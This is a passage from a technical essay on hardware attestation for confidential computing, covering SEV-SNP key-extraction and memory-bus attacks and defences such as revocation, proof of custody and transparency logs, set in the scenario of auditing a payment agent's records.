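Shen and Qin published an attack in May 2026 that works without physical access to the server. The attacker needs administrator control of the host and the ability to install old firmware, which server management tools can provide. They tested the attack on a third-generation EPYC (Milan) processor.

The attack has two stages. The first lets the attacker run code on the secure processor through an old firmware version. AMD had disclosed the underlying flaw in 2021, but no update can remove it because it is in code built permanently into the chip. AMD limited the damage by raising the firmware's version number, so that an attacker using the old firmware could sign only as the lowest version. Shen and Qin found that this limit holds if the attacker uses only the first stage.

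The second stage extracts the root seed, s₂₅₅ in the earlier description. The attacker can then calculate the key for every firmware version, including those AMD has not released. Raising the minimum firmware version no longer helps, because the attacker can forge a report that meets any minimum.

AMD published an advisory about the first stage. It told the researchers that the second stage needed no action, because it depended on the first, which exploited a flaw AMD had already disclosed. This response doesn't address the main problem, which is that the second stage lets attackers calculate newer keys. AMD's remedy for the old flaw depended on attackers being unable to do this.

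The first stage does not work on Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors, which check the firmware again after decrypting it. Shen and Qin demonstrated the second stage only on Milan, so the complete attack has so far been demonstrated only there. They did not show whether later processors protect the seed any better, so a new way to run code on a later secure processor might expose its seed too.

On Milan, the alternative signing key that AMD derives for each cloud provider may not be a safe substitute for the chip's own versioned key. AMD's system uses the chip's key to protect the provider's key during delivery, and Shen and Qin write that the provider's key inherits its security guarantees.

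Recent software attacks on SEV-SNP include two from 2026, Fabricked and StackWarp. AMD has issued firmware and microcode updates with higher version numbers for flaws of this kind. A minimum-version rule works in those cases unless the attacker has stolen the root seed.

### Should a threat model exclude physical attacks?

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no mitigations for TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel takes the same position on its own products, citing a 2021 paper in which it said that its server memory encryption gives only limited protection against someone with physical access.

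Asad and colleagues defend SEV-SNP's exclusion of physical attacks from its threat model. In a public cloud, the company that runs the hypervisor usually also houses the hardware. The threat model assumes that this company's software is hostile but that the company will not attack the machine physically. Asad and colleagues think recent attacks "confirm rather than refute" the exclusion, because stopping physical attacks requires a different and much more expensive kind of defence, which the host generally has to provide.

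This is a reasonable division of work for a large cloud provider. The forum essay describes Google data centres with armed guards, biometric access control and constant surveillance. Installing equipment on a live server there would probably involve several people, any of whom might report it. The provider would also risk its business by helping one customer falsify a payment record.

If the payment agent's server is in the audited company's own building, the company faces none of these obstacles. It can open the case whenever it likes, and $1,000 of equipment is cheap compared with the proceeds of a large fraud. The company is also the auditor's main suspect, and the manufacturers exclude this kind of attacker from the threats they claim to protect against.

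Chuang and colleagues found the same mismatch in existing products. Manufacturers design server TEEs for data centres with a trustworthy operator, but many blockchain projects use them so that nobody has to trust the operator. One such project, BuilderNet, assembles blocks of transactions for Ethereum. The researchers showed that a malicious operator could profit by trading ahead of BuilderNet's users without detection.

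Some descriptions of the technology encourage this use. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that TEEs let one party run the chip while others secure it and control the data. TU Graz's *Past the Perimeter* (2026), the abstract of a talk on BadRAM and Battering RAM, lists spying on the memory bus among the threats that confidential computing promises to resist.

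The manufacturers have stated their exclusion openly. Attestation is still useful, but the exclusion makes an attestation report from a machine in the suspect's possession weak evidence against that suspect. Blockchain networks seem to have reached a similar conclusion. According to the forum essay, every network that published a response to the 2025 attacks either already had other controls on who could join or added them afterwards.

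### Refusing processors and revoking keys

The simplest response to the Milan attack is to stop accepting Milan processors. The verifier's owner can do this by removing AMD's root key for Milan from the list of trust anchors. Companies with Milan servers then have to replace them or do without attestation.

Refusing affected processors doesn't work as well against attacks on the memory bus. Chuang and colleagues say their results affect nearly all server TEEs on the market, so a verifier that refused every affected processor would have very few left to accept.

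Revocation is more precise, because a manufacturer can withdraw one processor's certificate without affecting the others. But somebody has to discover the theft first. A company that stole the key from its own server wouldn't report it, and the forged reports contain no sign of the theft.

Revocation can be slow even after someone discovers a problem. *TEE Anchor* notes that somebody has to report the problem to the manufacturer and then wait for the manufacturer to act. In 2022, vulnerable platforms kept their trusted status for months after disclosure, according to a timeline by the security blog Unmitigated Risk.

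A verifier could look for forgeries itself by recording which processor each report names. If a processor that normally runs one payment agent appears to run ten, some of the reports may be forged. A careful forger could evade this check by producing only one false report at a time.

### Proof of custody

Another option is to accept only processors that a trustworthy organisation keeps in a secure building. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, point out that ordinary attestation shows what code is running but not where. Several schemes try to add the missing information:

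| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Where it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner, or somebody acting for it | Intel | No built-in revocation |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | Intel, AMD and Arm | Still a prototype |
| AMD's provider-specific signing key | AMD, for participating cloud providers | AMD | Intended only for cloud providers |
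| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud provider, through a TPM | Intel, and systems with similar features | Harder to integrate, and adds the TPM's own weaknesses |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organisations, whose members inspect the machine | Processors with a unique identifier | Slow, because somebody has to check each processor |

In the first two schemes, the organisation signs a statement containing the processor's unique identifier. The verifier appraises the evidence as usual, then checks that the identifier in the statement matches the one in the evidence or in the manufacturer's certificate. In tests, *TEE Anchor* added about five milliseconds to verifying Intel evidence.

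Checking that a cloud provider has endorsed the processor remains useful after a key theft because the manufacturer's certificate ties each key to one processor. If a company steals the key from a server in its own basement and forges a report, the certificate identifies that server's processor, which no cloud provider has endorsed. To pass the check, the company would have to steal a key from a machine inside the provider's data centre.

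An ownership endorsement can become outdated. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach explain that if somebody removes an endorsed server from the data centre, it can keep producing acceptable evidence until the endorsement expires or the provider updates its records. For this reason, *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) requires every endorsement to have an expiry date. Intel's tool sets that date five years ahead by default, though Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney recommend shorter periods. Under the default, a server sold after one year could still appear to belong to its old owner for another four.

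*TEE Anchor* lets an organisation revoke its own certificates without waiting for the processor's manufacturer. On Intel machines, a factory reset also gives the processor a new identifier, so old endorsements no longer match.

The auditor must also consider who signed the statement. *TEE Anchor* accepts any organisation as the signer, including the audited company. A valid certificate from that company would show only that the server belongs to the party under suspicion. A cloud provider or another custodian with no interest in the payment would be a better signer.

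According to the forum essay, Amazon's own signature identifies a Nitro Enclave as Amazon's, and Microsoft provides a certificate linking a virtual TPM to Azure. When the essay appeared, Google had no equivalent for its TDX and SEV-SNP machines, so somebody could run Google's published firmware in a basement and get a report that looked as if it came from a Google data centre.

Proof of custody doesn't prevent software attacks. The Milan attack could work inside a guarded data centre if the customer rents a whole server and has enough control over its firmware. A hostile host can also interfere with a guest without changing the launch digest. Shen and Qin cite research in which the host injected code into the guest's kernel through hardware-description tables that the launch measurement did not cover. Data Center Execution Assurance addresses part of this problem by also checking the hypervisor,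 which Intel's endorsements leave out.

### Evidence from several manufacturers

A payment service could require two machines with processors from different manufacturers to approve each payment. A forger with a stolen Milan seed would then also need an Intel key. If an uncompromised machine rejects a payment that the other approves, the disagreement reveals the problem.

Using servers from two manufacturers protects against a flaw in one manufacturer's design but not necessarily against a dishonest operator. Attacks on the memory bus affect both Intel and AMD, so a company with physical access to both servers could attack each in turn. Having two independent organisations each hold one of the servers would be a stronger defence than buying them from two manufacturers.

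The machines also need a task with a predictable answer, which rules out comparing the replies of two language models. Each machine could instead run ordinary code that checks the supplier, amount and expiry date against the mandate. Disagreement would be a clear warning, though the check would not show whether the model was right to propose the payment.

According to the forum essay, a single honest operator may be enough to detect a false result, but any dishonest operator can leak confidential data. The second machine should therefore receive only the data it needs to check the mandate.

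### Old records after a key theft

Suppose that in October the auditor examines the payment of 20 March and learns that somebody has stolen the server's attestation key. The company still has the nonce from March. It could use the stolen key to sign a new report with that nonce, the March firmware version and any measurement it likes. The auditor could not tell this report from a genuine one.

A dated receipt from an independent transparency log helps if somebody registered the evidence, or a record containing its hash, in March. The company can forge a March report in October, but it can't get a March receipt for the forged report without the log operator's help. A dated result from an independent verifier can also help in this way, as long as the verifier's key is safe.

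However, the receipt shows when the evidence existed, not when the theft took place. If the company had already stolen the key in January, it could have forged the evidence on 20 March, registered it immediately and received a genuine receipt.

Somebody may have found a weakness before researchers disclosed it, so the disclosure date doesn't establish when keys were first at risk. On Milan, the risk goes back years before the software attack. Shen and Qin cite 2021 research showing that attackers with physical access could extract the seeds of AMD's first three generations by disturbing the processor's power supply. A company with a Milan server in its own building could have done this long before the March payment.

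The auditor therefore needs to know who could have attacked the server before the receipt's date. Dated proof of custody can help to answer this:

| Server's location and control | Evidence registered on 20 March? | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| At a cloud provider until the company bought it in June | Yes | The company had no physical access before the evidence existed, so a later theft does little harm to it |
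| At a cloud provider until the company bought it in June | No | The company could have forged the evidence after June |
| In the company's building since January | Yes | The evidence has not changed since March, but the company could have forged it then |
| A Milan server at a cloud provider, with its firmware under the company's control | Yes | The company could have forged the evidence by March without physical access |

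If the manufacturer revokes the processor's certificate in October, the verifier will reject genuine evidence from March along with the forgeries. An auditor checking the March evidence then needs an archived copy of that month's revocation list to confirm that the certificate was valid at the time. But the key may have been stolen long before the manufacturer revoked the certificate.

If the company steals the guest's record-signing key instead, it can sign new records with old dates, but it can't obtain old receipts for them. The payment service's own record of the €4,200 doesn't depend on either key, so the auditor can still use it to check the amount and the recipient.
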